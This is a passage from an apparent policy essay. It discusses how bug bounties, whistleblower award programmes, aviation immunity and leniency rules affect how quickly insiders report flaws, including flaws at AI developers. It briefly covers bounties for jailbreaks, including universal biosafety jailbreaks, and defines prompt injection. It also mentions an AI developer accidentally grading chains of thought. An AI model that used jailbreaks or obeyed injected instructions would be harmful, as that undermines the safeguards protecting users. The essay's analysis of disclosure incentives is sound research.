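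Wang and colleagues calculate elasticities by dividing the rise in bugs by the rise in Google's average payment, but that average also goes up when a larger share of the bugs are serious. In the comparison programmes, average payments rose by 76% even though Google hadn't changed the posted rewards, presumably because researchers happened to submit more bugs that earned higher rewards. The same effect influences the elasticities for the main programme. Dividing by the 222% rise in the posted maximum instead would give an elasticity of about 4 for the top tier. Researchers responded strongly by either measure, even though the average payment was $16,626, about a sixth of the advertised maximum.

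The total number of bugs no longer rose when Wang and colleagues excluded flaws in Google's cloud products, which had made up about 40% of the bugs. The number of top-tier and high-merit bugs still rose among the remaining 500, which came from 266 researchers. Google moved cloud flaws to a separate programme in October 2024, and the announcement may itself have attracted attention. This might explain why the total rose only when cloud flaws were included. So might a large grant that Google offered to some of its best researchers in December, which drew them away from the main programme.

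### Who found the extra bugs

After rewards rose, about as many newcomers joined each month as before, and the vast majority of newcomers never find a valid bug. However, a small group of very productive people arrived after July 2024, and they account for much of the overall rise. Existing researchers found fewer bugs in total than they used to, which is normal as people lose interest or move on. But they found more of the most valuable ones, which suggests that the new rewards redirected their efforts.

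Wang and colleagues explain this pattern by distinguishing professional researchers from incidental ones. Professionals earn a good part of their income from bugs and will move to whichever company or type of flaw pays best. Incidental researchers notice a flaw while using a product for something else. They need a bounty large enough to make documenting the flaw worthwhile, but raising it further has little or no effect on them. The data can't confirm this explanation, because Google doesn't know what else its researchers do for a living.

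Most insiders are like the incidental researchers. The contractor wasn't looking for flaws, so her bounty has to compensate her for the burden of reporting, and raising it further may achieve little, as in Schmolke and Utikal's experiment. But that burden is usually much greater for an insider than for an outsider, so a sum that satisfies someone who found a bug in Gmail could be far too small for her. Hired testers are more like the professionals, and a developer could probably shift their efforts toward the flaws it fears most by paying more for them.

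### More flaws, or the same flaws sooner

None of this measures how early researchers disclosed flaws. After July 2024, some researchers may have searched harder, while others may have decided to report flaws they had known about for months. Wang and colleagues dated each bug by when the report arrived, so both would appear as extra bugs.

A burst of reports to Google in July, followed by fewer afterwards, would suggest that researchers had been holding back flaws, while a gradual climb would suggest new searching. Reports of exceptional merit climbed gradually, with no clear jump in July. Reports of bugs in the most critical tier jumped by about two a month and then climbed too. Part of that jump could be flaws that researchers had held back, but it could also come from the new categories.

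The difference matters because a developer can get more reports without getting any of them earlier. A bounty may persuade a tester to spend another month attacking a model and find flaws the developer would otherwise have missed. But more searching doesn't help when the contractor already knows about the open checkpoints and only has to report them.

### When the money arrives

Some companies pay as soon as they have confirmed a flaw, while others wait until they have repaired it. Microsoft switched several of its programmes to payment on confirmation in 2019. Payment on repair makes the reporter wait for engineers whose priorities she can't influence, and she may get nothing if the company decides not to repair the flaw. This arrangement works particularly badly for jailbreaks, since a developer may never repair one completely.

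In 2021, Facebook, now Meta, promised to add a bonus to bounties it was slow to pay. The bonus was 5% if it paid 30 to 59 days after receiving everything it needed to reproduce the flaw, 7.5% after 60 to 89 days, and 10% after 90 days or more. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a 90-day wait costs the reporter only about 1.2% of the bounty, so the bonus more than covers it. The bonus probably mainly gives the company a reason to pay on time.

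People show little present bias about money, so these rules may help more by assuring insiders that they will be paid than by paying them sooner. An insider who has seen colleagues wait half a year for an answer may reasonably doubt that she will be paid at all, and a fixed date removes that doubt.

### Waiting for a better price

The terms of OpenAI's latest bounty increase, in November 2026, reduce the temptation to hold back a flaw until rates rise. OpenAI applies the new rates to every report for which it had not yet awarded a bounty, and pays the difference on bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

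A researcher who reported a flaw to OpenAI in October therefore lost little or nothing by not waiting for the increase, but one whom OpenAI paid in mid-September missed it. The increase more than quadrupled, on average, the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws. If researchers expect future increases to work the same way, they would gain by holding back a flaw only if the next increase were more than a month or so away, and outsiders can rarely predict one that far ahead. An insider might hear about it in a planning meeting, so a bounty for staff would need to backdate increases further.

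Rewards can also fall. Google reduced its payouts for flaws in its Chrome browser in May 2026 and raised some of them in October, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*. The October change quadrupled the base reward for memory corruption, a common type of flaw, to $2,000. A researcher who withheld such a flaw from September to October could have gained $1,500, but one who withheld a flaw in April in the hope of an increase would probably have regretted it. Unpredictable changes make waiting risky, but they also annoy the researchers a company depends on.

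Other parts of OpenAI's new terms affect timing less obviously. Short campaigns offer separate bonus pools for testing newly launched features, which works like a deadline and brings testing closer to the release. A five-tier loyalty scheme pays larger bonuses at higher tiers, so a researcher just below the next tier might report minor flaws first and hold back a serious one until they reach it.

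OpenAI also multiplies the base bounty for high-quality reports, because a reliable demonstration of an attack helps engineers isolate the bug. But people who wait to report until they have a demonstration may never report at all, like the naive contractor who planned a full write-up instead of a two-line note and sent nothing. A programme can avoid this problem by letting people send a short note first to secure their place, and add the demonstration later without losing the multiplier.

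### Only the first reporter gets paid

Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* uses the name "first reporter wins" for the usual rule, under which anyone who reports the same flaw later gets nothing. How strongly the rule encourages people to report early depends on the risk that someone else will report the flaw first.

Researchers have estimated this risk for ordinary software. In 2017, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities and concluded that two or more people independently discover 15 to 20% of them within a year. They found a rate of 12.6% within 60 days for Chrome. That year, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 exploits that their owners had kept secret. They estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection each year, and that an exploit and its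 underlying flaw last 6.9 years on average before public disclosure.

The RAND collection is the closest thing to data on holding back vulnerabilities, and its owners rarely lost out by waiting. They may have kept flaws that others were unlikely to find, which would explain part of the gap between the two studies. But neither study shows how many bounty hunters hold flaws back, because bounty programmes only record flaws that someone has reported.

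These rates are low compared with those in the theory. With a β of 0.7, a $50,000 bounty made the contractor report at once only if the weekly risk was at least 11%. Spread evenly over time, the Chrome figure is about 1.6% a week, and 20% a year is about 0.4% a week. To make her report at once, the bounty would have to be roughly $290,000 at the higher rate and $1 million at the lower one. With a more realistic β of 0.95, about $44,000 and $133,000 would be enough.

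The rates could be quite wrong for an insider. Thousands of people search Chrome for flaws, while perhaps a dozen can see the contractor's checkpoints. But those dozen use the same tools every day and could easily stumble on the same flaw. A developer could check how often two staff members report the same flaw. If that is rare, the first-reporter rule won't do much to make anyone report sooner.

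A company's own staff can also find a flaw before an outside researcher reports it. Since 2019, Microsoft has paid the first outside reporter in full even if its engineers already knew about the flaw. This protects researchers from losing their reward because of an internal discovery they couldn't have known about, or because the company falsely claims to have made one. The policy also removes some of the pressure to report quickly. An insider needs this protection more than most, because a manager who dislikes her report could otherwise say that the team was already working on the problem.

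The rule of paying only the first person to report a flaw is hard to apply to jailbreaks, and Google cites the difficulty of identifying duplicates as one reason it excludes them from its bounty. If nearly every jailbreak counts as new, researchers don't need to report quickly to be paid. If the developer treats all similar jailbreaks as duplicates, a researcher can lose the bounty to an earlier report that looks nothing like hers.

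### AI tools and the race to report

The 2017 estimates come from a time when people did most of the searching. AI tools now find flaws that people overlooked for years. *Stronger with every update* (Google, 2026) describes an agent, built on Google's Gemini model, that searches the Chrome code. It found a flaw that had been there for more than 13 years and would have let an attacker who had already broken into part of the browser read files on the user's computer. Google now uses such tools to find and fix hundreds of security bugs.

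Outsiders have similar tools. The security company XBOW used an OpenAI model to build a complete attack on Chrome in six days and earned a record bounty of $250,000 (Cubbins, 2026, *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit*). People who run the same few models over the same code will probably find many of the same flaws, so duplicates should become more common. For a $50,000 bounty to make the contractor with a β of 0.7 report at once, the weekly risk for Chrome would have to be about seven times the 2017 figure. An increase that large no longer seems far-fetched for flaws in widely available code.

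Developers are also using these tools on their own systems. In what OpenAI calls its Defense Factory, engineers use its models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and to test fixes. In November 2026, OpenAI announced plans for an internal "security sprint" in which researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, would join its own teams in using its models to attack its systems. If an insider knows of a flaw in the code or the access controls and doesn't report it, the tools might now find it first, as a careless colleague might. A company could make staff aware of this at little expense by publishing a monthly count of the tools' finds internally.

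AI tools that search code are less likely to detect that a manager skipped a safety test or misreported its result. The pre-emption risk for breaches of procedure may therefore have changed much less, although OpenAI used an automated detector to find that it had accidentally graded chains of thought.

The same tools have also flooded bounty programmes with worthless reports. Many reports were already weak, and Google tells people who report bugs that about 90% of reports have little or no practical significance for security. In March 2026, open-source maintainers complained of AI-written reports that lacked specific details (Axios, *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026).

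Several programmes ended or paused their bounties. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* reported that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had ended its bounty. The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws in open-source projects, stopped accepting submissions at the end of March. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended payments but still credits people for valid reports, according to heise online's *Due to AI*. Google paused its open-source bounty until 2027 because of a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", according to a statement quoted in Poireault (2026), *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*. Google's programme was one of the two comparison programmes in the 2024 study, so nobody could repeat that study in quite the same way today.

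Other companies changed whom they pay or how much. GitHub split its bounty programme into a public scheme and a private one (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Google cut its Chrome bounties in May amid a surge in AI-assisted reports, but SecurityWeek notes that the company still expected its total payments for 2026 to exceed the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025. One would expect lower payments per flaw and a larger total if tools have made flaws easier to find.

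The flood of machine-written reports could also hurt insiders, who didn't cause it. A security team that receives thousands of these reports may start to ignore them, as the prosecutors did in the experiment by Mechtenberg and her co-authors, and a contractor's hesitant two-line note looks much like one of them. Nextcloud now accepts only reports that people have checked by hand and can support with screenshots. A rule like that filters out spam from strangers, but it also makes reporting harder for an insider who is only half sure of what she saw. A developer knows who its staff and contractors are, so it can send their reports to a separate queue and ask for less proof.

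### What AI developers pay for

OpenAI's highest bounties are for ordinary security flaws. It raised its top bounty from $20,000 to $100,000 in 2025 (*Security on the path to AGI*). In November 2026, it kept that base maximum for exceptional critical findings and added bonuses that can bring the total to $172,000. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports the maximum as nearly $172,000. Other critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, can earn a base bounty of up to $30,000.

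Google mainly raised its top rewards in 2024, whereas OpenAI mainly raised its middle ones. If OpenAI's researchers respond as Google's did overall, quadrupling the average payment would bring in about 60% more bugs and cost more than six times as much. This estimate is very uncertain because it relies on one study of another company, and AI tools have since made searching much easier. Still, Google's experience suggests that OpenAI would have got a stronger response by raising its top rewards.

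Bug bounties pay less for unsafe model behaviour than for security vulnerabilities. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose a real risk of abuse or harm but are not security vulnerabilities, such as an AI agent that performs a harmful action at scale or reveals proprietary information about its reasoning. The journalist Tom Quinn reported a maximum payment of $7,500. At the time, the security bounty paid up to $100,000. Researchers who can look for either kind of problem will probably spend their time on security, and staff may conclude that the company cares more about security flaws.

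Biological misuse is an exception. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats its whole set of biosafety test questions, from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). It also made the temporary bounty a permanent private programme. The company may pay smaller awards for partial successes, at its discretion. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a similar jailbreak in 2025.

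Google used to handle AI flaws in its programme for product abuse. In 2025 it moved them into a separate AI bounty with clearer rules on what counts and how much it pays, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. At launch, the top award was $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses, and the bounty still excluded jailbreaks.

Exclusions of this sort are common. Piao and colleagues surveyed companies that sell AI products and found that only 18% mention AI risks in their disclosure policies. Of the policies that address these risks, 90% include the theft of a model through its outputs, and 71% include prompt injection, where instructions hidden in a document or web page take control of a model. Only 45% include harmful output, and 27% include jailbreaks. Companies seem most willing to accept flaws that resemble familiar security problems, with a clear owner and a possible fix.

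These bounties cover only some of the problems insiders see. The open checkpoints are a familiar kind of security flaw, and an outsider who found them might earn tens of thousands of dollars. A failed safeguard might qualify if it leads to a harmful action that the reporter can demonstrate in a released product. None of these bounties covers breaches of the developer's own safety procedures. Most flaws in a model still in training don't qualify either, because outsiders can't test the model. The staff and contractors who could report such flaws are usually barred from claiming bounties.

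### Bounties for staff

Google tells employees who open its reporting form that the page might mention monetary rewards and asks them to ignore this. Staff can at least use the same simple route as outsiders. But employees who read about a possible payment and then learn that they can't receive it may be put off, like the whistleblowers below the threshold in the study by Berger and her co-authors.

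A few software companies pay their staff for reporting flaws. Netscape, which made one of the first web browsers, reportedly had an early scheme of this kind in the 1990s. More recently, Dynatrace, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, and Pluralsight, which sells technical training, have opened bounties to their employees. This very limited record shows that a company can run a staff bounty, but no study of these schemes gives counts from before and after a change in the reward, as Google's does. Companies that tried a staff bounty and dropped it, perhaps after catching someone planting flaws, also had little reason to publicise it.

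A staff bounty could be used to test whether rewards affect how soon people report a flaw after finding it, which records about outsiders can't establish. The company's access logs often record when an employee first opened the faulty directory or ran the failing test, and the time from then to the date of the report is a rough measure of delay. A company with two similar departments could pay one on the day of the report and the other when the flaw is repaired, or change the reward in only one of them, and see whether the delay shrinks.

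## Records from government award and immunity programmes

Unlike bug bounties, government awards go mostly to employees, who report fraud and tax evasion rather than software faults. The largest awards run to millions of dollars. Nearly all the data is American because the United States has run these programmes the longest.

The oldest programme still in use comes from the False Claims Act, under which private people sue over fraud against the government. The whistleblower files the lawsuit in secret, and the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to join it. A company that loses may have to pay up to three times the damage, plus penalties. The whistleblower keeps 15 to 25% of the money if the department joined and 25 to 30% if it didn't. Only the first person to file can claim, so a whistleblower who waits risks losing the award to someone else.

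### When courts made lawsuits more profitable

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) tests whether money brings people forward by using three court rulings that raised awards for reasons unrelated to the amount of fraud. Simply comparing places with large and small awards would reveal little, because awards are also larger where there is more fraud. The 94 federal district courts are grouped into 12 regions called circuits, and each circuit's appeals court makes decisions that bind only the district courts below it. When one appeals court makes whistleblower lawsuits more profitable, the courts in other circuits can serve as a comparison.

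In 1994, the appeals court for the 9th Circuit limited the Justice Department's power to influence settlements in cases it hadn't joined, which gave whistleblowers more room to bargain. In 2002, the 8th Circuit let whistleblowers recover more than they had claimed in their first complaint. In a 2007 case, the 7th Circuit allowed penalties far larger than the damage. Dey and colleagues used 5,138 lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012 to compare the change in the affected courts with the change elsewhere over the same period. The two groups had followed similar trends before the rulings.

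The affected courts received 6.9% more lawsuits. An average district court had only 2.88 a year, so this is roughly one extra lawsuit per court every five years. The increase is hard to convert into an elasticity because the rulings changed bargaining power and possible recoveries, and nobody knows how much more money whistleblowers expected to receive as a result.

The extra lawsuits don't seem to have been weak ones. The Justice Department's investigations, which averaged 409 days, became 36.5% longer, or about 150 days. The share of cases it joined and the share that ended in a settlement each rose by about 3%. Dey and colleagues take this as a sign that whistleblowers were bringing better information. To test whether the department had instead worked harder because there was more money to recover, they also checked the lawsuits it files without a whistleblower, and found that the rulings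 had much smaller effects on those.

Keeping an investigation secret can delay urgent repairs. Most cases stay secret for about two years so that the government can investigate without the company's knowledge. That may be worthwhile for billing fraud, but if the contractor reported the open checkpoints this way, they could stay open for that long. A similar programme for AI flaws would need to let the authority warn the developer immediately.

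### What whistleblowers gain and lose

Dey and colleagues estimate that someone who files a lawsuit can expect about $140,000 on average. They multiply an 18.5% chance of a settlement by an average settlement of $3.8 million and a typical share of 20%. Whistleblowers filed 12,643 lawsuits between 1987 and 2018 and received more than $7 billion, which gives a much higher rough estimate of about $550,000 per lawsuit. A few very large recoveries can raise an average like this, and the 18.5% chance of a settlement implies that more than four in five whistleblowers get nothing.

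Dey and colleagues matched up to 1,168 whistleblowers with coworkers of the same gender and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same firm. The whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3 to 8.6% lower than their coworkers' one, five and ten years after filing, a loss of $5,500 to $6,500 a year. At $6,500 a year, $140,000 would cover more than 21 years of losses.

The true loss could be larger, because the income figures are the median for the neighbourhood where each person lived. Someone who lost a job but kept the house would appear to have lost nothing. Whistleblowers were also more likely to face court judgments and claims on their property soon after filing, but they were no more likely to go bankrupt or divorce.

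Of the employees who had first raised the problem at work, 37% said in their lawsuits that the company had fired them, and 20% reported no retaliation. According to these employees, companies ignored 60% of the allegations and opened an internal investigation into 6%. These figures rely on the employees' accounts and cover only cases where the company's response led to a lawsuit. Among 89 whistleblowers with profiles on a professional networking site, the average gap between jobs was about a year, and 52% moved to a job at least as good as their old one. People whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep such a profile.

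For an ordinary employee, $140,000 is nearly three years' pay. Dey and colleagues doubt it is enough to persuade senior managers to sue, and it probably would not persuade a well-paid AI researcher with shares in the company either. It might matter a great deal to someone who rates a model's answers for an outside vendor.

### Paying for harm already done

The size of a False Claims Act award depends on how much fraud the company has already committed, but much of the public benefit comes from stopping further fraud. Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, measured this benefit for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people. For four groups of large, successful cases, he compared spending on the treatments involved with spending on similar treatments that no lawsuit had touched. The settlements came to $1.9 billion.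 In the five years after the lawsuits, Medicare also spent about $18.9 billion less than it otherwise would have, but the whistleblowers received no share of that saving.

Leder-Luis chose some of the largest successful cases, so his ratio of savings to settlements won't hold for whistleblowing in general. But whatever the ratio is, an award based on past harm will underpay people who report early.

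### How the securities regulator treats delay

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects, provided the sanctions exceed $1 million. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), it awarded more than $60 million to 48 people that year and received about 27,000 tips, roughly 12,000 of them from two people.

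The SEC adjusts each award within a range of 10 to 30%, based on how the whistleblower behaved. The eCFR's *Criteria for determining amount of award* lists a timely first report among the reasons for a larger percentage and "unreasonable reporting delay" among the reasons for a smaller one. To assess delay, the SEC considers whether the whistleblower knew the facts but took no reasonable steps, whether she came forward only after learning of an investigation, and whether she had a legitimate reason to wait. Since December 2020, the SEC has also applied a presumption in favour of paying the full 30% when that comes to $5 million or less, but a whistleblower who delayed unreasonably usually loses this presumption.

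The SEC reduced eight awards for delay in fiscal 2025, perhaps one in six of those it made. The National Law Review's *SEC Awards Whistleblower $1.25 Million, Lowers Award Due to Unreasonable Delay* (2022) reported that the SEC lowered an award of $1.25 million in March 2022 even though the information had prompted the whole investigation. By contrast, the law firm Outten & Golden describes a whistleblower who promptly alerted the SEC to a continuing investment scheme and received a 30% award.

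The rule makes waiting unprofitable only if the sanctions grow slowly enough. Suppose they would be $2 million today and rise by $200,000 a month. An insider who reports now gets 30%, or $600,000. If a delay would reduce her percentage to 20%, she would have to wait more than five months to earn more than that. If it would reduce her percentage to 10%, she would have to wait more than 20 months, during which somebody else could report first. A large reduction should therefore deter most people from waiting.

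The SEC must pay a qualifying whistleblower at least 10% of the sanctions collected, but only if the sanctions exceed $1 million. An insider who waits until a violation is serious enough to pass that threshold therefore gets an award, while one who reports early enough to keep the sanctions below it gets nothing.

Some of the SEC's other criteria work in the opposite direction. The SEC can raise the award percentage because the misconduct was severe or prolonged. It can also consider potential harm, which should help people who report early, but even at a high percentage the award will be small if the sanction is small.

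### The 120-day window

The SEC protects an employee who tells her company first from losing her place to someone who goes straight to the regulator. If she reports to the SEC within 120 days of her internal report, the SEC treats her as having reported on the earlier date (Iwasaki, 2025, *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards*). If the company investigates and passes its findings to the SEC, she gets credit for those too. She must still contact the SEC herself, because telling another agency or a journalist is not enough to qualify, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions*.

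The SEC considered making internal reports compulsory when it wrote its whistleblower rules. The Federal Register's *Securities Whistleblower Incentives and Protections* (2011) records that commenters were sharply divided, and that the SEC decided to encourage internal reporting instead of requiring it. Whistleblowers who take part in a company's own reporting system can receive a larger award.

The window also works as a deadline for insiders prone to procrastination. A naive insider who has told her manager may keep planning to write to the regulator next week, but by about day 119 she has a good reason to do it. The deadline doesn't encourage her to report internally sooner, because the 120 days start only when she makes that report.

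The Justice Department opened a pilot programme in August 2024 to reward information about certain corporate crimes, and widened the list of crimes in May 2025. It copied the SEC's reporting window for insiders and added one for companies. If the department confiscates more than $1 million, it can pay an insider up to 30% of the first $100 million left after compensating victims, and up to 5% of the next $400 million. Unlike the SEC, it doesn't guarantee a minimum, so an insider who meets every condition could still receive nothing.

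If a whistleblower reports internally and then goes to the US Justice Department within 120 days, the department treats her as having reported on the earlier date. The company also has 120 days from her internal report to report the misconduct itself. If it does so, cooperates and repairs the damage, it can usually avoid prosecution, even if she reached the department first. This deadline gives compliance staff a reason to act quickly on internal reports, and the SEC's rules set no comparable deadline.

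### How long the money takes

A False Claims Act whistleblower waits four years on average between filing and payment. The other programmes measure their published waits from different starting points, so the figures in this table are not directly comparable.

| Programme | Award | Minimum case | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act | 15–30% of the recovery | None | 4 years from filing to payment |
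| SEC | 10–30% of sanctions collected | Sanctions over $1 million | Over a year for a decision, after the case has succeeded |
| Commodity regulator (CFTC) | 10–30% of sanctions collected | Sanctions over $1 million | Over 2½ years from the deadline for claims to the award |
| Tax authority (IRS), main programme | 15–30% of proceeds collected | Over $2 million in dispute | 10.9 years from claim to payment |

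The SEC figure comes from an inspector general's audit, which found that before late 2019 the wait had been nearly four years, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Whistleblower Program Improved With More Work Ahead, IG Says* (2022). The figure excludes the investigation, which can take years by itself. After a successful case, people have 90 days to apply, staff collect statements from the investigators, and a committee issues a preliminary decision that the applicant can contest. Final decisions fell from 315 in fiscal 2021 to 214 in fiscal 2023, while tips rose by about half, according to a letter from the SEC (2024) to Senator Charles Grassley. The pace has since picked up, and Outten & Golden count more awards in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

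The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *FY 2024 at the IRS Whistleblower Office* reports that whistleblowers to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) waited an average of 10.87 years for an award in the main programme and 9.8 years in a discretionary one that handles smaller cases. Most of this time went on audits, appeals, lawsuits and collecting the money, because the IRS can't pay until the taxpayer has lost every right to get the money back. According to the IRS's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2025), the office paid awards in the main programme an average of 48 days after it was legally able to.

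With a present-bias factor (β) of 0.7 and a discount rate of 5% a year, a guaranteed award of $100,000 that arrives after 10.87 years is worth about $41,000 to an insider today. Present bias accounts for less than a third of the loss, so shortening a ten-year wait to one year would raise the award's present value mainly by reducing ordinary discounting.

The IRS can pay awards sooner by paying for the finished part of a case without waiting for the rest. Such payments made up 89% of the award money in fiscal 2024. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates trading in futures and similar contracts, wants to save time on smaller awards. In June 2026, its *Whistleblower Award Determination* (2026) proposed a presumption of 30% for awards up to $5 million, modelled on the SEC's, so that staff would no longer argue over the exact percentage. The agency worries that long waits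 could discourage future whistleblowers, but it gives no measurement of how many.

A new Justice Department programme for price-fixing and related crimes has been quicker. It opened in July 2025 and had made its first payment, of $1 million, by May 2026, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *New Whistleblower Rules Encourage A Nation Of Paid Informants* (2026). The first payment from any new programme is bound to be fast, so this is weak evidence of how long later whistleblowers will wait.

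None of these authorities can pay on the day of the report, because each takes the award from a penalty that doesn't exist yet. An authority with its own budget could pay a modest sum once it had confirmed a dangerous flaw, and add a share of any penalty later.

### Whether awards discourage internal reports

Internal reports matter most for early disclosure because a company can usually fix a flaw faster than a regulator can. But an employee whose internal report stops the problem may lose the award, so she has a reason to say nothing at work while she builds her case for the regulator. The law firm Hogan Lovells Cadwalader warns that large awards may encourage staff to bypass their employers in this way, but it gives no figures.

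Iwasaki describes the same danger and adds that a threshold or a percentage award might lead employees to let the harm grow before telling even their own company. But he calls the common claim that awards considerably discourage internal reporting "unjustified". He thinks most people also care about others and won't let the damage grow for a month if telling the compliance department could stop it.

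Iwasaki tested this in 2020 with an online survey of 315 American adults. They imagined being an assistant manager at a car company who finds that new cars lack a device for reducing harmful emissions. The supervisor does nothing. The manager can go to the compliance department at once or spend about four weeks gathering evidence for the regulator. He also classified participants as prosocial or individualistic based on how they divided sums of money between themselves and another person.

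A modest award seemed to be enough for most people. Of those who wouldn't have gone to the regulator without an award, 73% said they would for $200,000. Iwasaki then asked how large an award would stop participants from reporting internally first, if a successful internal report meant losing the award. Among prosocial participants, 61.1% said they would always report internally first, compared with 45.5% of individualistic participants.

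These answers are less reassuring than Iwasaki's conclusion. Nearly four in ten of the prosocial participants named a sum that would make them skip the internal report, even though they knew the emissions would continue in the meantime. However, the question assumed they would lose the whole award, and the 120-day window removes part of that risk. Some risk remains because a company that acts early enough may never face a sanction above $1 million.

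The court records suggest the opposite. Just over half of the employees who sued had clearly told someone at work first, usually a supervisor or top management and very rarely a hotline. Dey and colleagues found no fall in the share of lawsuits that followed an internal report after the three rulings. The 95% confidence interval ranges from a fall of 1.5 percentage points to a rise of 3.3.

That result is fairly precise, but lawsuits rose by only 6.9%, so the share of whistleblowers who told their employers first couldn't have moved far. If all the extra whistleblowers had bypassed their companies, the share would have fallen from about 54% to 50%. The interval excludes a fall that large, so at least some of them must have spoken to their employers first. Dey and colleagues suggest that larger awards persuaded more people to sue after their companies had ignored them.

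The lawsuits leave out employees whose companies listened, and they don't show how long anyone waited before speaking up. Someone who noticed a fraud in January and told her manager in November counts as an internal reporter, as does someone who told her manager the same afternoon. The rulings raised existing awards, whereas Iwasaki's participants compared an award with none. The two results are compatible if a small increase changes few people's reporting route and a very large award changes many, as Iwasaki's earlier model implies.

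The SEC used to publish the share of award recipients who had reported internally first. Most had, although the SEC doesn't require it. *Going Darker*, a critique on the *University of Illinois Law Review*'s website, criticizes the SEC for dropping this and other statistics from its report for fiscal 2022. The report for fiscal 2025 doesn't include the share either, so outsiders can no longer see whether it is changing as awards become better known.

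Award programmes elsewhere are too new to show whether awards increase reporting by insiders. For *The Inside Track*, Lockhart (2024) reviewed the evidence from the United States and Canada and interviewed 39 regulators, lawyers, whistleblowers and others. She concludes that awards have increased insider reporting, but notes that research still depends heavily on American data and on experiments, and that reports nobody makes are even harder to measure.

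### Immunity for pilots who report within ten days

In December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood an instruction while approaching Washington and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake in the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report their mistakes and near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes the names before it shares anything, and returns a dated slip to the pilot as proof of the report.

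The system pays nothing. If the FAA later learns of the violation from another source, a pilot who can show the slip keeps her licence and pays no fine, although the FAA can record that she broke the rule. She must have sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when she became aware of it or should have. The violation must have been inadvertent, and it must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. She also can't have had another violation on her record in the previous five years. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

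Filing a report acts as free insurance for a pilot. Suppose the form takes an evening that she values at $100, a suspension would cost her $20,000, and she thinks there is a 5% chance the FAA will pursue her. The report is then worth $1,000 to her, or $700 with a β of 0.7. If she is naive, she will still put it off, but only until the tenth day. Without the ten-day limit, she might wait until the FAA sent her a letter, and by then another crew could have made the same mistake.

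Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew now send in roughly 100,000 reports a year, even though they aren't paid for them. It is uncertain how much of this is due to the immunity. Everyone has been covered since the start, so there is no comparison group, and many people also report because they want to prevent crashes. The ten-day limit must affect when some of them report, but we can't tell from the totals how many would have reported as quickly without it.

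A time limit that runs from the date of the mistake works well in aviation because radar, cockpit recorders and controllers often establish that date. It might suit the contractor too, since access logs show when she first opened the directory. A developer could promise not to punish her for opening it if she reports the fault within ten days. She opened the directory on purpose, out of curiosity, so a promise that covered only inadvertent violations, as the FAA's does, might not protect her.

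Immunity appeals only to people who fear a penalty. An engineer who notices a failed safeguard but has broken no rule gains nothing from immunity, though he might still value anonymity.

### Lower penalties for companies that come forward

Companies can also earn leniency from the US Environmental Protection Agency by reporting their own violations quickly. If a company finds a violation through its own audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60 days, the agency waives the part of the fine that reflects how serious the violation was. It can still take back any profit the company made by breaking the rule.

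*Coerced Confessions*, a 2008 paper by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, found that facilities were more likely to disclose their violations under this policy if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed, and if the authorities had recently taken enforcement action against them. This fits Kaplow and Shavell's theory that offers of leniency work only when offenders expect to be caught.

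In 1993, the Justice Department made immunity for price-fixing automatic for the first company to confess before an investigation had begun. By its own account, applications rose from about one a year to about one a month. Cartels may not have confessed sooner, though. Some may have come forward only when they were about to collapse anyway, and Gärtner noted that firms in the European Union tended to apply after a long delay. In 2022, the department added a requirement that companies report promptly after discovering the crime.

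Such conditions can give a company its own reason to reward staff for reporting problems internally and quickly. Under the environmental policy, the 21 days begin when any employee or agent has good reason to believe that there may have been a violation. If a contractor keeps quiet for a month, the company can therefore lose its reduced fine before any manager has heard of the problem.

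## Cases of insiders who exploited, withheld or disclosed

Award records show how many people came forward and roughly what they earned, but individual cases give a better idea of why some employees spoke up and others didn't. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. They spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, reading interviews and press coverage. The cases date from 1978 to 2020, and at least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders.

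The table gives some of the results. It shows a range where the sources left some cases unclear. The lower figure counts all the unclear cases as a no, and the upper figure counts them all as a yes.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| First report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing | At least 67% |
| First report to someone outside the organisation | 50% |
| Last report to someone outside the organisation | At least 83% |
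| Moral motive | At least 87% |
| Grudge | At least 33% |
| Financial motive | 27% |
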